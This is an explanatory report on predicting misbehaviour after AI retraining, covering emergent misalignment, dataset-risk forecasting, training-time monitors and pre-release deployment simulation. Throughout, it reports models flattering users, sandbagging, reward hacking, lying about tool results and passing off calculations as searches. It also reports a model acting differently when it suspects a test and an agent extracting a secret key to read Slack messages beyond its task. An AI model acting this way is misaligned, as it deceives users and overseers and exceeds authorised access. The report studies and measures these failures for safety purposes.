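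From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for advice restraint fell by 2.44 points (95% interval 1.67 to 3.17), while the average of all nine scores fell by only 0.32. The fall in advice restraint lowered the average by about a quarter of a point, and gains in some scores offset part of the other losses. Unwanted advice is a mild failing, but an average would hide a serious one in the same way. GPT-5.4 later recovered 1.71 points on advice restraint. An explicit instruction to listen instead of advising raised GPT-5's score by 3.46 points, so a change to the system prompt alone can outweigh the effect of a new model. However, two judges from other developers measured less than half of that gain.

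OpenAI had no score for sycophancy when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The rollout finished on 25 April and OpenAI began to reverse it on 28 April, according to its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before release, the update did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction, which it later called the wrong decision. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release tracked sycophancy, so there were no rates from earlier versions to extrapolate from. OpenAI traced the change partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (see "Can training data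 show what harm retraining will cause?").

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It did so because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI found the problem by testing the finished model, after it had already paid for the training.

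Decisions like this also distort the public record. Outside researchers cannot test a model that the company never releases, and they can rarely test an update that lasts three days. Comparisons between released versions therefore leave out some of the worst results of retraining, and the updates they cover are probably safer than the full set that developers train.

### Predictions registered in advance

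All the forecasts above use results that were already known, which makes it easy to choose a method that makes them look accurate. A fairer test is to write the forecast down before the new version exists. Huang and colleagues did this on 25 May 2026, when they recorded 11 predictions about models due between August and October. The predictions are still unresolved, and they plan to publish the outcomes with the final version of their paper.

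The registration was internal, so outsiders have to trust the date. Williams and colleagues instead filed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a public registry (see "How accurately can a new version's misbehaviour be forecast just before release?").

The number of correct predictions will mean little without a baseline. Among 26 earlier updates in the study, the update to GPT-5 was the only one in which advice restraint fell by more than a point, and the next-largest fall was 0.47. Someone who always predicted "no large fall" would have been right 25 times out of 26, but would have missed the one case where a warning would have been useful.

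## Can training data show what harm retraining will cause?

Records of earlier versions don't show what the next retraining will change. But when a retraining is planned, the developer already has the data that will cause much of the change. If the developer could tell from this data which harmful behaviours would follow, they could fix the data before paying for the training. Researchers have tried to predict these behaviours from the text of the data and from the model's internal numbers during training.

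### Narrow data, broad harm

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary programming requests answered with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It said it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world. Training on matched examples of secure code did not have this effect. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after training on data with a narrow flaw.

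Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models. One of their prompts was an unfinished sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with the speaker ending the friendship when trained on secure code, and with the speaker hunting the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code. The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. In the original experiment, the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked because they gave interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

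A reviewer who read the insecure code would probably predict only more insecure code, because nothing in it concerns violence or power. According to one explanation for the wider misbehaviour, summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a general tendency to misbehave fits the training data better and is more stable than a tendency to write insecure code while behaving well otherwise, so training tends to produce the general tendency.

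Training data that looks good can also cause harm. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers also caused it, to a lesser degree.

The same data can have different effects depending on the model and the training settings, and a forecaster who knows only the data can't predict these differences. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models twice, changing only the random seed. Two models became significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code in both runs, and three others did so in only one run. All 12 became more misaligned after training on reckless medical advice. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on the insecure code with 3% of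 the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), misalignment fell by about three quarters, and the model still learned the task almost as well.

### A forecast for each model, dataset and failure

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of over 5,000 forecasting questions with known answers, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Each question names a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as sycophancy or deception. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make that failure meaningfully more common.

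Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 replies with one kind of flaw in one subject. In the finance dataset, for example, the replies give exact market predictions without admitting any uncertainty. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and GPT-5 kept only those that showed the flaw but would probably not be flagged by a safety reviewer. Six more datasets contain accurate answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two public collections of training conversations, and most of these datasets have flawed replies mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

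#### When a failure counts as emerged

The researchers measured each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, one of them misaligned. They sampled 20 answers per question before and after fine-tuning and compared how often the model picked the misaligned option. An outcome counts as "emerged" only if it meets two conditions.

- The rise is statistically significant. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each question with itself before and after training, must give a p-value below 0.05.
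- The rise is larger than harmless training would cause. Any fine-tuning shifts a model's answers a little, so the researchers also trained each model on the accurate datasets. The average rise must exceed m + K·s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rises after this harmless training. They set K separately for each model, so that no more than 5% of harmless results would pass by mistake.

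Suppose harmless training raises a model's rate of sycophantic choices by 0.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If K is 2, a flawed dataset must raise the rate by more than 1 point (0.4 + 2 × 0.3) for sycophancy to count as having emerged. A rise from 3% to 3.8% is too small, even if it is statistically significant, but a rise from 3% to 5% probably means that sycophancy has emerged.

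With 200 paired questions, a rise of half a point can be statistically significant. The second condition therefore removes many trivial results, but some remain. Among the emerged cases from datasets with flaws, 15% involved a rise of less than one point. The forecast also gives only the probability that misbehaviour will increase, not the new rate, so nobody can calculate its multiplicative error.

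#### Stronger models and new datasets

A developer usually wants a forecast for a model more capable than any whose results are known. Chen and colleagues therefore held out the five most capable of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and fitted their forecaster on the other 12. They also held out nine datasets. Each of the 426 cases in the main test pairs a held-out model with a held-out dataset.

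This test is harder than predicting new combinations of familiar models and data, but the researchers already had the results when they designed the forecaster. The held-out models were also less capable than the frontier models used as rival forecasters, so the test does not show how well the method works on the most capable systems of 2026.

### Four signals and one equation

The forecaster combines four numbers, all available before anyone trains the target model on the new data.

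- Base rate (α). This is how often the failure mode emerged in the earlier training runs. Some failures emerge far more often than others, whatever the data.
- Data-corruption reading (γ). GPT-5 searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 rows, and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then uses the report and some of the rows to score, from 0 to 100, how coherently the data would push a model towards the failure mode. The forecaster averages five such scores.
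- Broad spillover (B). This is the dataset's highest γ for any of the failure modes. Emergent misalignment often spreads beyond the original flaw, so data that strongly encourages deception may also make sycophancy more likely. Across datasets, B had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged.
- Model susceptibility (b). This is how often the target model already picks the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

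Logistic regression turns the numbers into a probability. Each signal is first converted to standard deviations above or below its average in the training cases. The fitted equation is

P(emerged) = σ(−1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b),

where σ is the same function that the probes for harmful replies use to convert a score into a probability.

If every signal is at its average, the forecast is σ(−1.97), or 12%. If the readers find a new dataset more corrupting than usual, so that γ and B are both one standard deviation above average, the sum rises to −0.07 and the forecast to 48%. If the failure mode's base rate is also one standard deviation above average, the forecast is 71%. With γ and B one standard deviation below average and the other signals at their averages, the forecast is 2%.

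The negative weight on γ corrects for a large weight on B. B is the maximum of the γ scores, so the two nearly always rise and fall together. The negative weight is therefore not evidence that corrupting data is safe. When the researchers removed γ and refitted the equation, the forecasts were just as good.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table compares the equation with other forecasters on the held-out cases. AUROC measures how well each forecaster ranks the cases, and the Brier score measures the error in its probabilities. A dash means the comparison here uses only AUROC.

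| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Four signals with logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Three frontier models, given results from weaker models on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 | – |
| Base rate of the failure mode alone | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| 17 frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 | – |
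| The target model, forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 | – |

Frontier models did poorly when they only read 100 examples and gave a probability. Even the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, ranked the cases less well than the base rate, which ignores the dataset. The models did better when they were also given a table showing what had happened to weaker models trained on the same data. A developer could get such a table by first training a few small, cheap models.

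#### Why accuracy alone misleads

The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases, or 22%, so a forecaster that always answered "no" would be right 78% of the time without ever giving a warning. Chen and colleagues therefore also scored the forecasters on a resampled set in which the failure emerged in half the cases, where always answering "no" scores 50%. The four-signal forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on this balanced set. GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted directly, scored 48.8%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%.

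A developer's cases would not be split evenly between failures that emerge and failures that do not, though. Suppose the forecaster is right 69.7% of the time for both kinds. In 100 cases with 22 real failures, it would catch about 15 and miss about 7. It would also raise about 24 false alarms, so only about 15 of its 39 warnings would be correct.

Many false alarms may still be acceptable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes a similar trade-off in forecasting which private text a model will memorise. A missed case means paying to train a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. A developer who reasons this way would act on lower probabilities of harm.

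A forecaster who gave every case a probability of 25%, roughly the rate in the training cases, would get a Brier score of 0.174. The four-signal forecaster's 0.134 is about 23% lower, a useful but modest improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as that forecaster when it had the four signals, but its score of 0.206 is worse than giving 25% every time, so its probabilities were of little use for estimating risk.

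The headline AUROC is uncertain too. The 426 cases come from only 27 pairs of model and dataset, so they are far from independent. Across 200 random splits of the models and datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82.

### What the forecast is based on

Most of the forecasting skill comes from judging how dangerous a dataset is. The base rate gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure mode, so a developer who used it alone to choose the dataset least likely to cause sycophancy would do no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). The average AUROC within a failure mode was 0.79 with all four signals, and 0.70 when the forecaster used only the base rate and the model's susceptibility, without reading the data.

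The forecaster is much worse at distinguishing between models than between datasets. Three of its four signals are the same for every model, and the fourth, the model's score on the questions before training, has only a small weight. Two models with the same score get the same forecast for a given dataset, even if one is much larger. But the way particular models respond to particular datasets, together with measurement noise, accounted for about 40% of the variation in outcomes. Chen and colleagues describe their forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. A developer can therefore use it more reliably to choose between datasets for one model than to predict whether a new model will react as the old one did.

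All the results come from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, in this case 1,000 per dataset. Commercial developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training reinforces those that score well, so there is no fixed set of replies to read beforehand. For example, one of the new training signals in the April 2025 GPT-4o update came from users' ratings, and it contributed to the model's sycophancy. A forecast based on example replies would have missed the problem with that signal.

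#### Does removing the flagged data help?

A forecast would be more useful if it showed which examples to remove. Chen and colleagues tested this on a mixture in which a quarter of the examples showed the assistant sandbagging, or deliberately giving weak help with code. A language model that checked the examples one by one caught 2% of these. With the forecaster's signals, it caught 21%, which still leaves most of them in place.

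They then used the forecaster's signals to remove 244 of 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, one of the two public collections. All 1,000 had already passed OpenAI's check of fine-tuning data. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered data caused less misalignment than the full set in all four models tested. For Qwen3.5-4B, the average rise in misaligned choices fell from 2.1 percentage points to 0.9. For GPT-4.1, it fell only from 1.28 to 1.17, and removing 244 random conversations instead reduced it more, to 0.73.

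Filtering made little difference in a test of open-ended behaviour. GPT-5.5 held conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1 and scored how concerning GPT-4.1's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. The average score was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the conversations, and 2.91 after training on the filtered ones. Chance could explain the difference between the last two scores. It could also explain the rise from 2.82, so there may have been little harm for the filter to prevent. The test therefore does not show that filtering is useless, but it gives no evidence that better multiple-choice answers lead to better behaviour in conversation.

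Removing data can also have side effects. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which deleting some people's private details from the training data made the model more likely to memorise other people's. A developer who filters a dataset would need a new forecast for the data that remains.

### Can a developer get a warning during training?

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If harmful behaviour appeared suddenly after a recognisable change in the model, they could stop training in time. In the runs where insecure code caused clear misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint that was still no worse than one trained on secure code. A full run has about 40 training steps of 128 examples each.

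| Model | Run | Last safe step | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 99% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment became detectable, so stopping early would have sacrificed little task performance. In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, misalignment stayed near zero until step 8, when the model had seen only about 1,000 examples, and then rose sharply.

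The right time to stop training is hard to know in advance. For Qwen3-235B, changing the random seed moved the last safe step from 24 to 12, so a developer who used the first run as a guide would have stopped the second too late. A step counted as safe if the test detected no significant difference, and a larger test might have detected one at an earlier step. When models were trained on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after they had learned about 39% of the task on average, and stopping early never preserved 90% of the task learning.

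#### Signs that precede the change

A warning sign would have to change before the behaviour does. One candidate is the gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient. Training calculates the gradient at each step to give the direction and relative size of the adjustments to the weights. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues reported a sharp switch to misaligned behaviour in a deliberately simple setup, along with a spike in the gradient norm and a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes.

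Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce these signs by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They saw an isolated gradient spike and a sharp turn in the weights around step 200, but neither matched the rise in misalignment. The turn did not reappear when they made the model misaligned a second time. Their comparison is imperfect because they compared the turn in one training setup with misalignment rates from another. Even so, a sign that appears in one run but not the next gives no dependable lead time, however early it came in a particular experiment.

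Changes in a model's style may appear before its alignment deteriorates. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Arnold and Lörch (2025), who separated the effects of fine-tuning into different kinds of behavioural change. Alignment deteriorated only after changes in style and persona had peaked. The change in alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour, so a monitor that tracked overall change would mostly measure other things. A shift in style could prompt a developer to test more often, but harmless training can change a model's style too.

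Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, instead built a monitor that measures each checkpoint's activations along seven directions related to alignment. On 468 checkpoints from datasets not used to build it, the monitor missed 1.8% of misaligned checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the others, with an AUROC of 0.989. Frequent checks with the monitor take much less computation than asking a model hundreds of questions each time. But it can only detect misalignment in a checkpoint that already exists, so it gives warning before the model is released, not before it changes. The main tests covered models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers note that other training setups may require recalibration.

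Some evidence also comes from reinforcement learning. Barez and colleagues describe a study of reward hacking, which occurs when a model finds a way to raise its training score while its replies get worse for users. Signs such as the diversity of the model's output and how far the model had moved from its starting point predicted future reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.82.

Most evidence for early warnings is retrospective, according to Barez and colleagues. Researchers usually train a model, find when its behaviour changed, and then search the saved checkpoints for a sign that appeared before the change. The test would be fairer if they chose the sign and the alarm threshold before training started.

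### Scoring data with the model's own activations

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or malice. Software can derive one from a written description of the trait. To score a dataset before training, a developer runs the examples through the model and uses a dot product to measure how far the resulting activations point along the vector. A high score suggests that training on the data would strengthen the trait.

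Barez and colleagues report that this method can flag both whole datasets and individual examples. Movement along the vector during fine-tuning also correlates strongly with changes in the trait, so developers can use the vector to monitor training. The score depends on how the particular model represents the data, which is information that a reading of the text alone doesn't provide and that Alignment Forecasting mostly lacks. The method requires access to the model's activations, and the developer must choose the traits beforehand.

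Zhang and colleagues provide separate evidence that a model's state before fine-tuning affects how it behaves afterwards. They recorded the model's activations for each test question before fine-tuning, then used them to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment between questions. This could help a tester decide which questions to ask first. However, the researchers needed scores from models they had already fine-tuned to fit the prediction.

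### When the text contains no clue

In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from text that a "teacher" model wrote, even though the text has no apparent connection to the trait. Barez and colleagues describe a student that acquired its teacher's hidden bias by training on sequences of numbers. Later work found that a small set of tokens carries the trait.

Inspecting the text of such data does not reveal the harm it will cause. A human reviewer would see only numbers, and GPT-5 would probably report no harmful pattern. γ and B would then be low for every failure mode, and the equation would forecast little risk. Filtering would also fail, because no row looks worse than any other. A developer who trains on text from another model therefore needs to know which model wrote it and how that model behaves.

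## How accurately can a new version's misbehaviour be forecast just before release?

Once a new version is trained, its developer can test it on real users' questions before any user sees the answers, rather than infer its behaviour from earlier versions or the training data. A forecast at this stage comes too late to save the cost of training, but the developer can still stop the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra because of its internal tests.

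Williams and colleagues used deployment simulation to forecast misbehaviour rates for successive models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, then compared the forecasts with the rates after release. The simulation usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly, but its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same.

### The five steps

1. Sample openings. The researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
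2. Generate replies. The unreleased model writes the next reply to each opening, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Audit the replies. An automated review searches for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer is not yet tracking.
4. Freeze the measurement and forecast the rates. The researchers add any important new behaviours to their list and fix the grader's instructions. The share of simulated replies that show a behaviour is the forecast for that behaviour.
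5. Check after release. The same grader, with the same instructions, labels real replies from the released model.

The forecast assumes that users will have similar conversations with the new model and that the replay reproduces the conditions of the real product. It does not require a past trend to continue. Each simulated conversation ends after one reply, so it leaves out how users respond to the new model. Simulating several turns did not clearly improve the estimates in early experiments.

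The audit is meant to catch behaviours that the developer has not thought of and so cannot forecast. Williams and colleagues know of only one new form of misalignment in ChatGPT during the period, calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 passed off browser calculations as searches. Their audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before release, even though the openings came from conversations with an earlier model. However, they ran this check when they already knew about the behaviour. The behaviour was also fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that an audit would find rarer ones that nobody expected.

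### What OpenAI forecast, and when

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. They come from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study excludes business customers, programmers who use OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. Eleven of the 20 tracked behaviours are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate. Most of the other nine are kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

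Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were released. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which are the main ones, on 20 April, after release. The team made these without knowing the outcomes, which nobody on it looked at until the next day. However, the developer did not have the main forecasts when it released the model.

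The researchers compared the simulation with the persistence forecast and with a method based on "challenging prompts", which are real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already uses these prompts in its safety tests, but they exist for only nine of the behaviours. Models fail on them far more often than in ordinary use, so the researchers fitted a line for each behaviour to convert the failure rate on the prompts into a rate for real conversations. Each fit used data from only three earlier models.

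### Did the rates move in the forecast direction?

For the nine behaviours that both methods forecast, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 92% of changes of at least 1.5-fold, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of that size.

The 92% figure is 12 of 13 cases, pooled from three releases. In a forum post, Williams and colleagues attribute the figure to the GPT-5.4 study alone, but only four of the 13 cases come from that release. In those four cases, the simulation was right every time and the challenging prompts were right twice.

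Three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions were about extremism. No version failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the method predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven. The gap also narrows when small changes are included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

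Before release, a developer knows only which rates the simulation predicts will change by a factor of 1.5 or more. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted changes that large from GPT-5.2's measured rates in eight of the 20 categories. The rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them and in the opposite direction in three.

Williams and colleagues' direction test avoids part of this problem by comparing simulated rates for the old and new models, so any bias that the two simulations share cancels out. A developer that wants to know only whether a rate will rise or fall should therefore compare two simulated rates rather than a simulated rate and a measured one.

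### How close were the forecast rates?

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, forecast and measured rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and that the largest errors can be roughly ten times as big.

The simulation's correlation and median error are less impressive when compared with those of persistence. Rates of the behaviours range from about two cases per 100,000 replies to more than 300, so a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which ones are common. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for persistence, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

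These are eight of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Error of simulation | Error of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
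| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation made its largest error on calculator hacking, predicting that the behaviour would become more than six times rarer when the rate actually tripled. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, although the behaviour was already known and on the list. All five of the simulation's errors larger than a factor of two were underestimates, which can falsely reassure a developer.

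#### The comparison with persistence

On the likelihood score that Williams and colleagues used for their formal tests, the simulation beat persistence for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. The p-value was 0.6567, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

Common behaviours carry the most weight in this score. The simulation gained most on lying about tools and lost most on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, so the average depends heavily on these three behaviours.

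The simulation had a smaller error than persistence for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. This grouping favours the simulation, because persistence is by definition wrong by at least that factor in the first group. Still, developers most need a forecast when the rate is about to change, and persistence never predicts a change.

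The p-values also depend on which set of forecasts is tested:

| Forecasts | Against persistence | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the researchers saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either method. The improved simulation did beat the challenging prompts, but the researchers then found two mistakes in the figures for its competitors. One had made the challenging prompts look worse. The other had made persistence look worse, because a copying error put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues say the corrected 0.047 does not count as confirmation, because they had already seen the outcomes.

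The challenging prompts also produced some very large forecasting errors. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts about non-violent crime, so the forecast was 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The measured rate was 11.4, close to the simulation's forecast of 12.0. Old failures were a poor guide in this case, as old attacks were for Gemma 4.

### Where the errors come from

A simulation can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because users' conversations have changed since the openings were collected. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these two sources of error by replaying its own conversations. Any difference between the rates in this replay and GPT-5.4's real rates comes from the replay environment. The effect of the change in conversations is the difference between this replay and a replay of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations.

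The two errors can compound or partly cancel. Suppose the replay environment halves the rate of some behaviour. If the old conversations lower it by a further factor of 1.5, the forecast is too low by a factor of 3, compared with about 1.33 if they raise it by the same factor.

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's software, and they say they have since fixed this.

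A better replay would therefore help most with misses such as calculator hacking, but these results do not show how well the corrected version forecasts a new release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) still describes the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. It forecasts that about 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would potentially break the harassment rules. That forecast covers the model without its filters, so OpenAI expected users to see fewer such replies.

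#### Change within one deployment

Rates of misbehaviour also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within each deployment and between one deployment and the next. The median variation across behaviours was larger within a deployment than between adjacent ones. Above the 75th percentile, variation was larger between deployments, so the biggest changes came with a new model. For a typical behaviour, though, the measured rate may depend more on which weeks are chosen than on the update.

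System-prompt changes confound this comparison, and chance probably adds to the weekly variation. GPT-5's 200,000 conversations cover about 14 weeks. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear less than once a week on average, so the ratio between two weeks could be large by chance alone.

Williams and colleagues drew their conversation openings from a long period to cover seasonal differences, but they now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

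### What happens with conversations two years old?

Williams and colleagues also tested forecasts based on much older conversations. They used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to replay 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. They still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

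*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with two more models, o3 and GPT-5. The correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the measured rates. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat data at a rate similar to its real-world rate. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the others.

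The two sets of conversations differ in other ways besides age. WildChat's users received free access in exchange for letting the researchers publish their chats, so they may have avoided sensitive topics. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, 3% consist of a single greeting, and few involve tools.

The increase from 1.75 to 2.44 therefore does not measure how quickly a forecast becomes outdated. A cleaner test would replay ChatGPT conversations from different months with the same model and keep everything else unchanged.

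### Does the model know that it is being tested?

A forecast can also be wrong because the model recognises the test and behaves differently than it would with real users. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this has already influenced alignment test results. If a model misbehaves less when it suspects a test, the forecast will be too low, and more test queries will not correct it.

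Real conversations contain fewer signs of testing than conventional tests do. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each was a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, often because of exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Many of the false alarms came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

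The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it replies, for mentions of a possible alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, but in 1.2% to 26.8% of the samples from two groups of alignment tests. In the simulation, the rates of such mentions and of reasoning about graders and oversight in general were both within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates.

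Small differences between a simulation and the real product can still matter. According to a reply to Williams and colleagues' forum post, unexpected tool errors can make a model suspect it is being tested, in both real and simulated conversations.

### Can the method forecast what agents do?

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, such as running commands, editing files and sending network requests. If an unreleased model made these calls on live systems during a test, it could cause the damage that the developer is trying to forecast. If the developer simulated the tools instead and their results were unrealistic, the model might behave differently than it would after release.

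Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to imitate the tools. They tested it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could read the original session, the code as it was at the time, and a database of earlier tool results. It also had read-only access to network services and could run some commands on a copy of the code.

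Another model then compared each real session with a simulated version and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers tuned both the simulator and this judge over eight rounds, so another judge might still notice differences.

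Early results were encouraging, though realistic sessions do not guarantee accurate forecasts of misbehaviour rates. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, it misbehaved at roughly the same rates as in the real ones. The simulation predicted slightly more misbehaviour for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. OpenAI also used the method for GPT-5.6, on ChatGPT conversations and internal sessions.

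The most recent forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor raised 34 severe flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, where "severe" means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one task, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

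Some categories changed in the opposite direction from the total. For example, flags for searching for passwords and other credentials were more common with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI published these figures on the day of release, so they are forecasts with no outcomes yet to compare them with. It also warns that the figures may not apply to outside customers.

Astra's reasoning also showed signs of evaluation awareness more often, in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap between those sessions and the simulated tasks. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either Astra or Sol showed signs of evaluation awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

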